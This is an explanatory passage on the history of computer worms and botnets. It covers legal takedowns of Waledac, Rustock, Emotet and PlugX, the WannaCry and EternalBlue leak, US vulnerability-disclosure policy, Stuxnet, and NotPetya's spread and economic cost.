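Microsoft's *R.I.P. Waledac* (2010) reports that the botnet's operators knew about the case, tried to flood the website of Microsoft's law firm with traffic, and threatened a researcher.

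The order that mattered was addressed to VeriSign, so nobody had to arrest the botnet's operators or even identify them. Microsoft also had much less to prove than a prosecutor, who must show guilt beyond reasonable doubt. To get the emergency order, it had to show that it would probably win.

| Legal basis | What Microsoft alleged |
|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | The operators had entered and damaged its computers and its customers' computers without authorization |
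| Anti-spam law | The emails had false headers and gave recipients no way to opt out |
| Communications privacy law | The botnet had intercepted emails |
| Trademark law | Spam and fake antivirus software had misused the names Microsoft, Windows and Hotmail |
| Trespass, conversion and unjust enrichment | The operators had used other people's property and profited from it |

The first of these, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, is the law under which Morris was convicted. As Lawfare points out, every botnet violates it, since a botnet is made up of computers entered without permission. The threat of prison had not deterred Waledac's operators, but the Act also gave their victims a right to sue.

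Waledac's machines could also pass instructions to each other directly, and security researchers disrupted that channel while VeriSign blocked the domains. Six months later, Microsoft reported that the botnet was still inactive and that it had seen no new infections. Existing infections remained, as they had with Conficker. Microsoft counted 70,000 to 80,000 infected addresses at the time of the takedown and just over 22,000 in March 2011, a fall of about 70% in 13 months. Conficker infections fell by about 40% in the median country over the same length of time.

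### Rustock's servers

Rustock was a larger spam botnet with about a million infected computers. It did not copy itself from machine to machine, but its operator controlled it the same way as a botnet built by a worm. The infected computers contacted fixed IP addresses instead of domain names, so locking domains would not have stopped them. Microsoft's *Taking Down Botnets* (2011) explains that the company therefore needed the servers themselves.

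The Waledac order had not allowed Microsoft to take physical property, so for the Rustock botnet its lawyer Richard Boscovich turned to a provision of trademark law that lets courts seize counterfeit goods, such as fake handbags, without warning the seller. Rustock's spam advertised fake versions of Viagra, a trademark of the drug company Pfizer, and Microsoft expected to find the text of the emails on the botnet's servers. The judge asked what authority the court had over companies that nobody was suing. Microsoft cited the All Writs Act of 1789, which courts had used to make telephone companies help with wiretaps.

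On 16 March 2011, US marshals and Microsoft staff visited five hosting companies in several American cities to take down the Rustock botnet. Krebs on Security (2011) reported that only two of the roughly 100 active control servers were outside the United States. Control servers had stayed online for 251 days on average, and one company hosting 16 of them said it had never heard of Rustock.

Rustock's output fell almost to zero that afternoon. Estimates of how much global spam fell depend heavily on the day used for comparison, because Rustock sent its spam in bursts, roughly every other day. IT Pro's *The impact of the Rustock takedown* cites Symantec figures showing a 40.4% drop from a week earlier, but Nisbet (2011), an analyst at Symantec, reported a drop of only 12% from one day to the next.

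Other spammers soon took over part of Rustock's business, and Rustock's operators were still free. Rustock had been sending 13.8 billion emails a day. eWeek's *Spam Volumes Dip Slightly as Bagle Botnet Fills Rustock Shoes* reported that the Bagle botnet was now sending 8.3 billion a day, also for online pharmacies.

The number of addresses infected with Rustock fell 56%, from 1,601,619 in March to 702,860 in June, according to IT Pro's *Microsoft chops Rustock botnet in half*. Waledac declined much more slowly. Microsoft had asked internet providers to contact affected customers in both cases, so the request alone does not explain the difference.

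### Changing the victims' computers

A month after the Rustock raids, the Justice Department filed its own civil suit to stop Coreflood, a botnet that had infected about two million computers and stolen bank passwords. The department went further than the Rustock takedown by replacing Coreflood's command servers with government ones and using them to order the malware on American machines to stop running. The FBI deleted the malware only where owners had agreed in writing.

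Later operations used search warrants, without first asking the computers' owners. An American magistrate judge can normally approve searches only in one district. Since December 2016, Rule 41(b)(6)(B) of the criminal procedure rules has let a single judge authorise remote searches nationwide if agents are investigating a violation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act's ban on damaging computers and the damaged computers are in at least five districts. Releasing a worm violates this ban. Malware on a victim's computer counts as evidence and as a tool of the crime, so agents may "seize" it, in practice by deleting or disabling it.

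**Emotet** arrived in email attachments, spread through its victims' networks and installed other criminals' malware for a fee. In January 2021, police from eight countries took over its servers from the inside, according to Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021). They replaced an Emotet update with their own file, which infected machines downloaded automatically. The machines then contacted police servers instead of criminal ones.

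The FBI described the method in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* (2021). Police had found about 1.6 million addresses infected with Emotet at some point since April 2020, and more than 45,000 computers in the United States still seemed to be infected. After nearly four weeks, only about 2,000 had received the file, because a computer had to be switched on and contact the right server to get it. The file did not remove other malware that Emotet had installed.

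The German federal police then distributed an uninstaller set to run on 25 April. They waited to collect evidence and to let owners find out that their machines were infected. SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police* gives the police's figure of more than 50,000 redirected systems. SecurityWeek's *Uninstall Command Completes Emotet Botnet Cleanup Operation* puts the clean-up at roughly a million computers, which appears to be an estimate of the whole botnet rather than a count of machines the police reached.

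PlugX is a spying tool, and one version of it is a worm that spreads between Windows computers on USB drives. The American government says China paid a hacking group called Mustang Panda to develop that version. The worm kept spreading after the group gave up the address of its command server. Researchers at the French security company Sekoia took over that address for $7. *Unplugging PlugX* (Aime and Meslay, 2024) reports that 90,000 to 100,000 infected IP addresses contacted it each day, and 2.5 million in six months.

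PlugX contained a command to delete itself, and anyone who controlled the server could send it. The FBI tested the command and, with the French police, sent it to American machines under nine successive warrants between August 2024 and January 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware* reports about 4,258 cleaned computers and networks. Other countries sent the command to 5,539 addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal*. The two figures add up to about a tenth of the addresses seen on a typical day. SecurityWeek noted that the command could not reach copies on USB drives that were unplugged at the time.

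### How long the effects lasted

Emotet returned less than ten months after its takedown. In *Emotet Returns*, Duncan (2021) reports seeing new emails from it on 15 November 2021. The uninstaller had worked well enough that the operators had to start again, and they rebuilt the botnet using computers that already belonged to another one, Trickbot (HKCERT, *Emotet malware is back and rebuilding its botnet via TrickBot*, 2021). Trickbot had itself survived a takedown in autumn 2020, after which Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues counted more than 140,000 Trickbot victims.

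It is unclear whether police arrested anyone from Emotet. HKCERT, Hong Kong's computer emergency team, wrote of two arrests, while OCCRP's *Europol* (2021) reported only that Ukrainian police had identified two suspects. Either way, enough people remained free to rebuild the botnet.

Waledac's operator also started again. In September 2011 Microsoft obtained an order against Kelihos, a botnet built much like Waledac, but new versions kept appearing. In April 2017 the U.S. Department of Justice filed a civil suit, *U.S. v. Levashov* (2017), against the alleged operator of Kelihos, a Russian named Pyotr Levashov. Spanish police arrested him while he was on holiday in Barcelona. He pleaded guilty in 2018, and prosecutors said he had also run Waledac and the older Storm botnet. Storm was one of the 20 worms used in the earlier estimate of *p*, where it was counted as having no convicted author.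 If Levashov wrote it, the estimate rises from 35% to 40%.

Kelihos suggests that a takedown combined with an arrest lasts longer than a takedown alone, though it is only one case. A takedown without an arrest still harms the operators. Dupont's *Bots, cops, and corporations* describes Microsoft's aim as making botnets less profitable. Lower profits reduce the gain from the crime in the deterrence formula but leave the expected punishment unchanged.

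### Botnets descended from Mirai

Botnets of cameras and routers are easier to rebuild because Mirai's code is public and the devices often remain vulnerable after a takedown. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Conducts Court-Authorized Disruption of Botnet* reports that in January 2024 the FBI used a court order to disable a network of hundreds of routers that Russian military intelligence was using for spying. Criminals had originally infected the routers with Moobot, a descendant of Mirai. The Russian officers who used the network were out of reach.

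Finding a suspect who could be arrested did not solve the problem either. In August 2025 investigators searched the Oregon home of Ethan Foltz, took control of Rapper Bot, another botnet based on Mirai's code, and charged him with aiding computer intrusions. Rapper Bot's attacks stopped, but the operators of a rival botnet, Aisuru, quickly infected many of the devices Rapper Bot had lost. In March 2026 American, Canadian and German authorities seized servers and domains belonging to Aisuru and three similar botnets, which together had infected more than three million devices. Canadian and German police also took action against suspected operators, but the American announcement did not name them.

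### Objections to takedowns

An order granted in secret can harm people who had no chance to object. One of Waledac's domains belonged to a man named Stephen Paluck, who said he had no idea that criminals were using it, and Microsoft eventually bought it from him. Microsoft made a far larger mistake in June 2014, when it took control of domains belonging to No-IP, a Nevada company that provides web addresses for home computers and small sites. Some of No-IP's customers were distributing malware, but millions of legitimate addresses also stopped working, and Microsoft returned the domains within days. Groups other than private companies have made such mistakes too. Dittrich writes in *Response to “How Microsoft Appointed Itself Sheriff of the Internet” (Part 2)* that the group behind the Mariposa botnet takedown, which led to arrests, also harmed bystanders and kept quiet about it.

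Seizing domains can also disrupt the work of researchers and police. In March 2012 Microsoft seized domains used by botnets built with Zeus, a kit for stealing bank passwords, but some of those domains were researchers' sinkholes. The Dutch security company Fox-IT complained that the seizure had damaged large investigations on three continents, as Krebs on Security (2012) reported. Fox-IT also accused Microsoft of using information that others had shared in confidence. Microsoft replied that it had told few people because the order depended on secrecy. But a judge who hears only one side cannot easily find out which domains belong to researchers.

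Microsoft's civil suits against botnets have also been debated as a form of private policing. *Thoughts on the Microsoft's "Operation b71" (Zeus botnet civil legal action)* (Dittrich, 2012) rejected the charge of vigilantism, since a federal court had approved Microsoft's action and US marshals had carried out the searches. Mark Rasch, a former computer crime prosecutor, worried less about who brought the case than about its reliance on trademark law, which was not written to protect the many other people whose data may be on a seized hard drive. He wanted a separate procedure for botnets with privacy safeguards. *Cybercrime Disruption through Civil Litigation and Equitable Remedies* (Hogan-Burney and Ramsey, 2023) replies for Microsoft that civil suits are imperfect but available now. By then the U.S. Department of Justice was also using the method, and it cited Microsoft's lawsuits as precedents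 in its case against the Dridex botnet.

Deleting malware without the owner's consent also carries a safety risk, because a faulty command could break a computer in a hospital. During the Coreflood case, a member of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said that only luck would prevent an accident. No serious accident is known from Coreflood, Emotet or PlugX. The PlugX warrants also barred the FBI from collecting the contents of files. The FBI told owners only afterwards, through their internet providers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Ninth Search and Seizure* justifies the delay by citing the risk that the hackers would change the malware. That reason was less convincing than usual, since the hackers had lost the only address that these copies of PlugX contacted.

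Better-designed malware can make all these methods much harder to use. A peer-to-peer botnet has no central server to seize, and Hiller cites a count of five times as many such botnets in 2013 as a year earlier. Defenders can still disrupt one by feeding its machines false information about each other, as the FBI and its partners did with GameOver Zeus in 2014. Its alleged operator, Evgeniy Bogachev, remains free in Russia. Digital signatures are another obstacle. Defenders could clean up PlugX because it obeyed whoever held its server's address, but Conficker's signature check ruled out a similar clean-up.

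## WannaCry and the leak of EternalBlue

On 12 May 2017 a worm called WannaCry began encrypting files on computers around the world and demanding $300 in bitcoin to unlock each machine. It spread with EternalBlue, an exploit that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had developed for spying and then lost. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw two months before the attack. The United States later charged North Korean programmers over the attack.

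| Date | Event | Days before the outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers publishes its first stolen NSA tools | About 270 |
| 14 February 2017 | Microsoft postpones its monthly patches | 87 |
| 14 March 2017 | Microsoft releases the patch | 59 |
| 14 April 2017 | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue | 28 |
| 12 May 2017 | WannaCry spreads worldwide | 0 |

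### What EternalBlue made possible

The flaw, another buffer overflow, was in Server Message Block, the Windows service that lets computers on a network share files and printers. Microsoft's *MS17-010* (2017) warned that an attacker could run code remotely by sending specially crafted messages to version 1 of the service. The service started automatically and handled the messages before anyone had logged in, so no user had to click on anything.

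Each copy of WannaCry scanned the local network and random Internet addresses for vulnerable machines. Windows' firewall, on by default since 2004, often did not help inside an organisation, because offices open the file-sharing port on purpose. One infected computer could therefore reach hundreds of others in the same building.

Halstead and Righetti call code like this an "elite exploit" because it needs no user action, gives the attacker high privileges and works against widely used software. They argue that writing one is much harder than any other part of making a destructive worm. They treat the leak as a natural experiment. Within eleven weeks of the Shadow Brokers publishing the NSA's exploits, two of the most damaging worms ever, WannaCry and NotPetya, had used them.

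WannaCry's history supports the argument. According to Symantec, the attackers had used an almost identical version against a few organisations between February and April 2017. It spread with stolen passwords, and hardly anyone noticed it. The comparison is imperfect because the attackers may not have wanted the earlier attacks to spread widely, but stolen passwords could not have taken the worm around the world in a day.

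### Who had not installed the patch

Most victims had a supported version of Windows and could have installed the patch for free. About 98% of the infected machines detected by the antivirus company Kaspersky ran Windows 7. The exploit tended to crash Windows XP machines before the worm could install itself, although early reports had blamed XP, which Microsoft had stopped supporting in 2014.

The best-documented victim is the National Health Service (NHS) in England. *Investigation* (2017), a report by the National Audit Office, which audits British public spending, examined WannaCry's effects on the NHS's 236 trusts, the organisations that run hospitals, ambulances and other services.

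| Effect on the NHS in England | Number |
|---|---|
| Trusts infected and locked out of devices | 34 |
| Trusts disrupted but not infected | 46 |
| General practices infected | 595 |
| Pieces of diagnostic equipment infected | 1,220, about 1% of the total |
| Appointments cancelled | 6,912 counted, about 19,500 estimated |
| Urgent cancer referrals cancelled | At least 139 |
| Trusts that had to divert emergency patients | 5 |

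Many of the 46 trusts that were not infected had shut down their own email and other systems as a precaution, because no central advice reached them in time. Staff used pen and paper instead. NHS organisations reported no cases of harm to patients, and none paid the ransom.

The trusts had received several warnings. In 2014 the government told them to plan their move away from Windows XP. Two official reviews in July 2016 warned that a cyber attack could cut off access to patient records. NHS Digital, the health service's technology agency, sent out alerts on 17 March and 28 April 2017 asking trusts to install the patch that would have stopped WannaCry. But the health department had no formal way of checking whether trusts had complied, and NHS Digital could not order them to act. NHS Digital had inspected the cyber-security of 88 trusts before the attack, and all of them had failed.

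About 5% of the NHS's computers and equipment still ran Windows XP. Some of these were scanners that only the manufacturer could update, and NHS bodies complained that manufacturers often gave poor support. But the National Audit Office reports that most infected NHS devices ran Windows 7. It adds that managing their internet-facing firewalls better would have protected trusts whether or not they had patched.

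Patching sped up after the outbreak, as it had when Code Red returned in 2001. By the evening of Sunday 14 May, 44% of general practices had applied the necessary patches. Many could presumably have done so up to two months earlier.

A year later, new British regulations let authorities fine operators of essential services, including hospitals, up to £17 million for poor security. The regulations came from an earlier European directive, so they were not a response to WannaCry, but they do put legal pressure on the owners of neglected computers.

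### The kill switch

Before encrypting anything, WannaCry tried to contact a long, meaningless domain name that nobody had registered, and it stopped if a server answered. Marcus Hutchins, a 22-year-old British malware researcher, noticed the name in a copy of the worm and registered it for $10.69. His job included tracking botnets by registering the domain names they contacted, so he routinely pointed this one at a sinkhole. He learned only afterwards that he had stopped the worm.

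Halstead and Righetti call the kill switch accidental and say the attack took seven hours to halt. The worm's authors may have meant the check to detect test computers, which researchers often set up to answer every request so they can see what malware does. If so, they forgot that anyone could register the domain name. Conficker's authors had avoided this mistake by making infected machines check a digital signature.

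Of the 34 infected NHS trusts, 29 were in the north, the Midlands and the east of England, which the NHS attributes to the worm reaching those regions earlier in the day. Another 21 trusts had machines that contacted the domain but did not lock up. Some of these machines probably caught the worm after Hutchins registered it, although others may have belonged to staff investigating the attack.

The kill switch did not repair infected computers, and it failed on networks where the worm could not reach the domain. Attackers used Mirai botnets to flood Hutchins's server with traffic, apparently hoping to revive the outbreak. Others released altered versions of the worm. In August 2018, 17 months after Microsoft's patch, a variant of WannaCry stopped production at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC.

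WannaCry's ransom payments totaled only about $140,000 by August 2017, but Halstead and Righetti estimate that it caused about $1 billion in damage. They think modest changes to the code could plausibly have raised the damage to the order of $100 billion.

### The prosecution of Marcus Hutchins

In August 2017 the FBI arrested Hutchins at Las Vegas airport as he was about to fly home from a hacker conference. Some years earlier he had written most of Kronos, a program that stole bank passwords, and a partner had sold it online. Hutchins pleaded guilty to two charges in April 2019. He faced up to ten years in prison, but in July the judge sentenced him to time served and a year of supervised release, citing his later work against malware.

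Hutchins had stopped writing malware well before his arrest, like the former virus writers Sarah Gordon interviewed in the 1990s. He was sentenced about five years after Kronos went on sale, so he was still free when WannaCry appeared. An earlier prison sentence would have kept him from writing more malware, but somebody else would have had to find the domain.

### What the NSA knew

The Washington Post reported soon after the outbreak that the NSA had used EternalBlue for more than five years, which puts its discovery in early 2012 or before. According to Packet Storm's *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft*, officials discussed during those years whether the flaw was so dangerous that they should reveal it. At first, the exploit crashed so many target computers that some at the agency called it EternalBlueScreen, after the blue error screen Windows shows when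 it fails.

The NSA warned Microsoft only after it learned that someone might have stolen EternalBlue. Nobody has published the date of the warning, but it probably came between August 2016, when the first stolen tools appeared, and early 2017. Microsoft declined to say whether the NSA was its source, and in its March 2017 bulletin it credited nobody with finding the flaw.

The NSA's warning to Microsoft gave everyone with a supported version of Windows a month to install the patch before the exploit became public. But an earlier warning would have helped more people. If the NSA had told Microsoft before April 2014, when Windows XP was still supported, the company would presumably have fixed XP as well. Windows 7 users would have had years instead of weeks to install the patch, and even slow organisations replace or update most of their computers in that time.

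The Shadow Brokers may not have been the first outsiders to obtain NSA tools. Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese hacking group had been using variants of some of them since March 2016, more than a year before the leak. One variant exploited a flaw closely related to EternalBlue's, and the same Microsoft patch later fixed both. Symantec thought the group had most likely captured the code when the NSA used it in an attack, which would mean that a state can lose control of an exploit just by using it.

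### How the United States decides which flaws to keep

Since about 2010 the American government has had a procedure for such decisions, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. An "equity" here is an agency's interest in the outcome. The White House published the rules in November 2017, six months after WannaCry. They work as follows:

1. An agency that learns of a flaw submits it if the flaw is new to the government and not publicly known.
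2. The NSA, which handles the paperwork, notifies the other agencies, and those with an interest recommend keeping or disclosing the flaw.
3. The agencies weigh four things: how much harm the flaw could do in other hands, its value for intelligence and police work, the effect on relations with companies, and the effect on relations with allies.
4. If they disagree, a board decides by majority vote. Its members include the intelligence agencies but also departments such as Commerce, Energy and the Treasury.
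5. If the board chooses disclosure, an agency tells the vendor, normally within seven working days. If it keeps the flaw, it reconsiders the decision every year.

The first of the four considerations covers much of what made EternalBlue dangerous, including how many people use the product, how badly an attacker could hurt them and how likely someone else is to find the flaw. The rules exempt some flaws, for instance when an agreement with a foreign partner or a private supplier forbids disclosure.

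It is not known whether EternalBlue went through the process. Schneier on Security's *Why the NSA Makes Us More Vulnerable to Cyberattacks* noted after the outbreak that outsiders could not tell whether the government considered every flaw, or whether it ever reviewed the ones it had kept secret.

### An exemption in the law

The NSA could legally build and use EternalBlue. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act states that it "does not prohibit any lawfully authorized investigative, protective, or intelligence activity" of American law enforcement and intelligence agencies. Other countries make similar exceptions for their own services. Whoever stole the exploit committed a crime, as did those who used it to build WannaCry, but by then the prohibition could not remove the exploit from circulation.

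A private programmer who wanted to write a worm like WannaCry would have to find a rare flaw and spend months making an exploit reliable, at the risk of prison. The exemption lets a state pay a team of specialists to do this work legally and keep the exploits for years. If somebody copies those exploits, the hardest part of the work becomes available to people who could not have done it themselves. An exploit is valuable because the flaw is secret, so no patch exists until the state reports the loss.

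States have also released worms. A Belarusian security company discovered Stuxnet in June 2010, and The New York Times reported two years later that the United States and Israel had built it to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Neither government has officially confirmed this. The plant's control computers had no Internet connection, so Stuxnet travelled on USB drives as well as over local networks. It exploited four previously unknown Windows flaws and the one Conficker had used. When it found the right model of industrial controller in the right arrangement, it changed the speed of the centrifuges while showing the operators normal readings. Stuxnet probably destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges.

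Stuxnet's developers took some care to limit its spread. A copy on a USB drive would infect no more than three computers, and the worm stopped spreading on 24 June 2012. It still reached about 100,000 machines, roughly 40% of them outside Iran, by Symantec's count. Most suffered little harm because they controlled no centrifuges. But once researchers had published their analysis, criminals quickly began to use one of Stuxnet's exploits, which ran code as soon as Windows displayed the icon of a malicious shortcut. Kaspersky found that more of its customers encountered attacks on this flaw than on any other in 2015 and 2016, even though Microsoft had released a patch in August 2010.

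The United States has prosecuted nobody for writing or releasing Stuxnet. James Cartwright, a retired general, pleaded guilty in 2016 to lying to the FBI about his conversations with journalists who had written about it, and President Obama pardoned him in January 2017.

### The case for keeping flaws

Supporters of keeping software flaws secret point first to their intelligence value. One former NSA employee told The Washington Post that using EternalBlue was "like fishing with dynamite". Secret flaws let a government read the messages of hostile states and terrorists who would never answer a court order, and a patch would end that access.

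They also argue that the government keeps few flaws. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review. Vendors had already fixed some of the other 9% before the agency told them. The first official figures for the whole government came much later, in the *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* from ODNI, the office that oversees American intelligence agencies. The appendix reports 39 disclosures in fiscal year 2023. Agencies had first submitted ten of these flaws in earlier years, so the government does sometimes reverse a decision to keep one. The appendix adds that nobody knows how many of the 39 have since been patched.

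The public cannot calculate from these figures what share of flaws the government disclosed. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* explains that the number of flaws submitted, and the number that loopholes kept out of the process, appear only in a classified report to Congress. Even a high share would not prove much, because an agency has the strongest reason to keep the few flaws that give access to the most computers, and those are also the most useful to worm writers. EternalBlue could count as a disclosure, since the NSA eventually reported it.

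Another argument for retention is that outsiders rarely find the same flaw. In 2017 researchers at the RAND Corporation studied more than 200 exploits for unknown flaws and estimated that other people discover and publish about 5.7% of them a year. At that rate, the chance that somebody else will have published a given flaw after *t* years is:

1 − (1 − 0.057)^*t*

After five years this comes to about 25%. Disclosing any of the other 75% would have ended the government's access and protected people from an attack that nobody else could yet make, unless another group had also found the flaw and kept it secret.

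But the calculation covers only independent discovery, and a thief can take a whole collection at once. The Shadow Brokers released several powerful Windows exploits on the same day. Fortune's *The Wannacry Cyber Attack Puts NSA Hacking Back Into Focus* (2017) reported that Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, criticised the government for "stockpiling" flaws that it often could not protect. Smith had reason to draw attention away from Microsoft's own mistake, but the leak had just shown that the government could fail to protect the flaws it kept.

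The last argument for secrecy is that if the United States disclosed every flaw it found, China and Russia would still keep theirs secret and would also benefit from American patches. Critics reply that a patch protects American hospitals and power stations whether or not other states reciprocate, and that countries with more computers have more to lose from unpatched flaws. Both sides' arguments are sound, so the right decision depends on the flaw. The case for telling the vendor early is much stronger for a flaw that lets an attacker take over most Windows computers without any action by their users than for one in a product that only a few foreign ministries use.

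### American and Chinese rules in 2026

The Equities Process is under strain because AI now finds so many flaws. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the number of flaws published each month doubled in 2026 and that half of those found by AI let an attacker run code remotely. *After the Flood* (Daniel, 2026) argues that the government must change how it decides which flaws to keep secret. Michael Daniel, who oversaw the process as President Obama's cyber-security coordinator, wrote the paper with the policy scholar Jason Healey.

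The Trump administration has focused on finding and fixing flaws faster. Under Executive Order 14409, it created Gold Eagle, a voluntary clearinghouse where AI companies and critical infrastructure operators can coordinate this work. The order put the Treasury in charge and required it to consult other officials, including the director of the NSA, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*. Experts interviewed for Geller's (2026) *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* called the government's promises overblown but thought Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first. The administration has also promised more offensive cyber operations, which could increase the government's demand for secret flaws, according to Zero Day.

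Chinese law gives the government early knowledge of software flaws. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* explains that companies must report them to a platform run by the industry ministry within two days. Most vendors need far longer than that to write a patch. The rules date from 2021 and also restrict researchers from publishing details before a patch exists or sharing them with foreigners other than the product's maker. The ministry shares the reports with other agencies, and Western analysts have found that these agencies include a branch of the Ministry of State Security, which carries out hacking operations. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. Inside Privacy's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law and Incident Reporting Regime* describes them as supporting AI and expanding enforcement.

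If AI raised the share of secret flaws that outsiders find each year from 5.7% to a hypothetical 30%, the chance of rediscovery within five years would rise from 25% to 83%. Keeping a flaw secret for as long as the NSA kept EternalBlue would then make much less sense. An agency that can quickly find replacements also gives up less by disclosing a flaw, so it could tell vendors sooner.

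## NotPetya and spread beyond the attacker's intent

On 27 June 2017, less than seven weeks after WannaCry, a worm called NotPetya entered companies through an update to a Ukrainian tax program. It spread with the leaked NSA exploits and also with stolen passwords, so it could infect computers that already had Microsoft's patch. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. Their target was Ukraine, but the worm also halted factories, ports and offices in other countries and hit companies in Russia.

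### From a tax program to a wiped disk

About 80% of Ukrainian companies used the tax program M.E.Doc, according to Halstead and Righetti. ESET's *Analysis of TeleBots cunning backdoor* (2017) reports that the attackers hid a back door in three M.E.Doc updates, released on 14 April, 15 May and 22 June. The back door fetched commands from M.E.Doc's own update server, so its traffic looked normal and there was no separate command server for defenders to seize.

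On 18 May the attackers used the back door to send out different ransomware, but it infected few computers. ESET suspects that M.E.Doc's makers had accidentally spoiled the attack by releasing a clean update the day before. Five days after the third infected update, the attackers sent out NotPetya. Companies that installed M.E.Doc's updates promptly, as security experts usually advise, had installed the back door too.

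NotPetya spread from the first computer through the rest of the company's network. It searched the computer's memory for the login details of anyone logged on, using code similar to Mimikatz, a tool that a French researcher created in 2011 (Columbia SIPA, 2022). It then looked for other computers on the network, copied itself to them with the stolen logins and started the copies with ordinary Windows administration tools. If the logins did not work, it tried EternalBlue and a second NSA exploit, EternalRomance (Gofman, 2017, *Advanced Threat Analytics security research network technical analysis NotPetya*).

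Between 10 and 60 minutes later, the infected computer restarted and showed a demand for $300 in bitcoin. Paying was useless because the attackers could not match a payment to a computer's decryption key. They probably used the ransom note to make sabotage look like ordinary crime.

### Why patching was not enough

The patch blocked both exploits, but a patched computer still accepted a valid administrator's password. Microsoft's *Overview of Petya, a rapid cyberattack* (2018) concludes that NotPetya spread more through stolen logins than through the exploits, probably because many organisations had installed the patch after WannaCry. One company had patched 97% of its computers, and the worm still infected the whole company.

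A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose a company has 1,000 computers on a flat network, meaning one without internal barriers, and 30 of them lack the patch. A worm that had only the exploits would stop after those 30. But suppose an administrator whose password works everywhere is logged on at 5% of the computers. The chance that at least one of the 30 is among them is:

1 − 0.95^30 ≈ 79%

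One such password is enough to infect all 1,000 computers. The company could reduce the risk in three ways:

- **Limiting administrator rights:** If powerful accounts were logged on at only 1% of computers, the chance would fall to 26%.
- **Finishing the patching:** With no unpatched computers, the worm could search only the machine on which it arrived, so the chance would be 5%, or 1% with limited rights as well.
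- **Segmentation:** The company could divide its network into 20 parts of 50 computers, block file sharing between them and give each part its own administrator accounts. A worm that entered one part could then infect at most 50 computers.

Patching helped, but a few unpatched computers could undo most of its benefit. Microsoft's *Update on Petya malware attacks* (2017) recommended segmenting networks and limiting account privileges as well as installing the patch. Blocking the administration tools that NotPetya used would have helped less, because a company needs at least one such tool to manage its computers remotely, and a worm with a valid password can use any tool left unblocked.

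### Maersk

At the Danish shipping company Maersk, a flat network let NotPetya do extensive damage. In a 2018 account for Wired, the journalist Andy Greenberg traced the infection to a single computer in Odessa on which the company had installed M.E.Doc. Adam Banks, Maersk's technology chief, told Computer Weekly that the worm infected 55,000 PCs and laptops within seven minutes and then "basically ran out of things to infect". It destroyed 49,000 laptops, about 1,000 of the company's 1,200 applications and more than half of its 6,200 servers.

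Maersk also lost its online backups and nearly every copy of the directory that recorded its users and their access rights. One copy survived by luck, because a power cut had disconnected it. Maersk's managers place it in Lagos, although Greenberg puts it in Ghana. In Riviera's *Maersk’s chief information security officer shares how the company changed*, Andy Powell, the head of information security, called this copy the only reason the company could recover. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025*, however, Banks estimated that it saved up to four weeks. An offline backup can greatly shorten recovery, although it does not prevent infection.

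Staff reinstalled 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers in ten days, while others handled about 80% of the usual cargo by hand. The business needed three months to recover fully.

Infosecurity Magazine's *#GartnerSEC* quotes Banks as saying that Maersk had been "not unusually weak". Greenberg found that some of Maersk's IT managers had warned in 2016 about poor segmentation and that Maersk had approved money for a redesign. Senior managers never carried out the redesign, partly because their bonuses did not depend on it.

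### What the attack cost

The usual estimate of NotPetya's total damage, $10 billion, comes from Tom Bossert, then the White House homeland security adviser, and nobody has published the calculation behind it. The best independent evidence is *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020), which begins with the losses that eight listed companies reported.

| Company | Reported cost | Share of its assets | Main effect |
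|---|---|---|---|
| Merck | $670 million | 0.7% | Could not fill orders for some products, including vaccines |
| FedEx | $400 million | 1.2% | Delays at its European subsidiary TNT Express |
| Maersk | $300 million | 0.4% | Port terminals and booking systems stopped |
| Mondelez | $180 million | 0.3% | Disrupted food deliveries |
| Reckitt Benckiser | $117 million | 0.5% | Production and shipping stopped at several sites |
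| Nuance | $92 million | 1.6% | Hospitals lost a dictation service |
| Beiersdorf | $43 million | 0.6% | Lost email for days and delayed sales |
| WPP | $15 million | 0.04% | Limited damage, because its systems were not fully integrated |

WPP's small loss is consistent with the argument for segmentation, although an advertising group may also find it easier than a shipping company to work without its computers. The eight losses total $1.8 billion. That may be too low, since Banks said in 2025 that the attack and recovery had cost Maersk $700 million, not counting lost revenue.

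Crosignani and colleagues then looked for losses among 233 customers of the eight companies. They compared each customer with firms of similar size in the same country and industry. A manufacturer that shipped with Maersk, for example, might be compared with one that used another shipping line. After the attack, the customers' annual profits, measured as a share of assets, fell by 1.3 percentage points relative to the other firms. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 2.5 points. The researchers put the customers' losses at $7.3 billion, which they call conservative. Customers with few alternative suppliers lost the most. The researchers found no clear effect on the eight companies' own suppliers.

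The two figures add up to $9.1 billion, close to Bossert's estimate. But the method can count some losses twice. If one manufacturer loses $10 million in profit to a rival, society has lost nothing overall, yet the gap between the two firms grows by $20 million. However, the study leaves out governments, hospitals and every company in Ukraine, where most of the infections were. Halstead and Righetti calculate that including these would raise the total to about $17 billion. Their other method starts from the Ukrainian finance minister's claim that the attack cost 0.5% of the country's GDP, and gives only $2.6 billion. The damage was almost certainly in the billions, and $10 billion is plausible.

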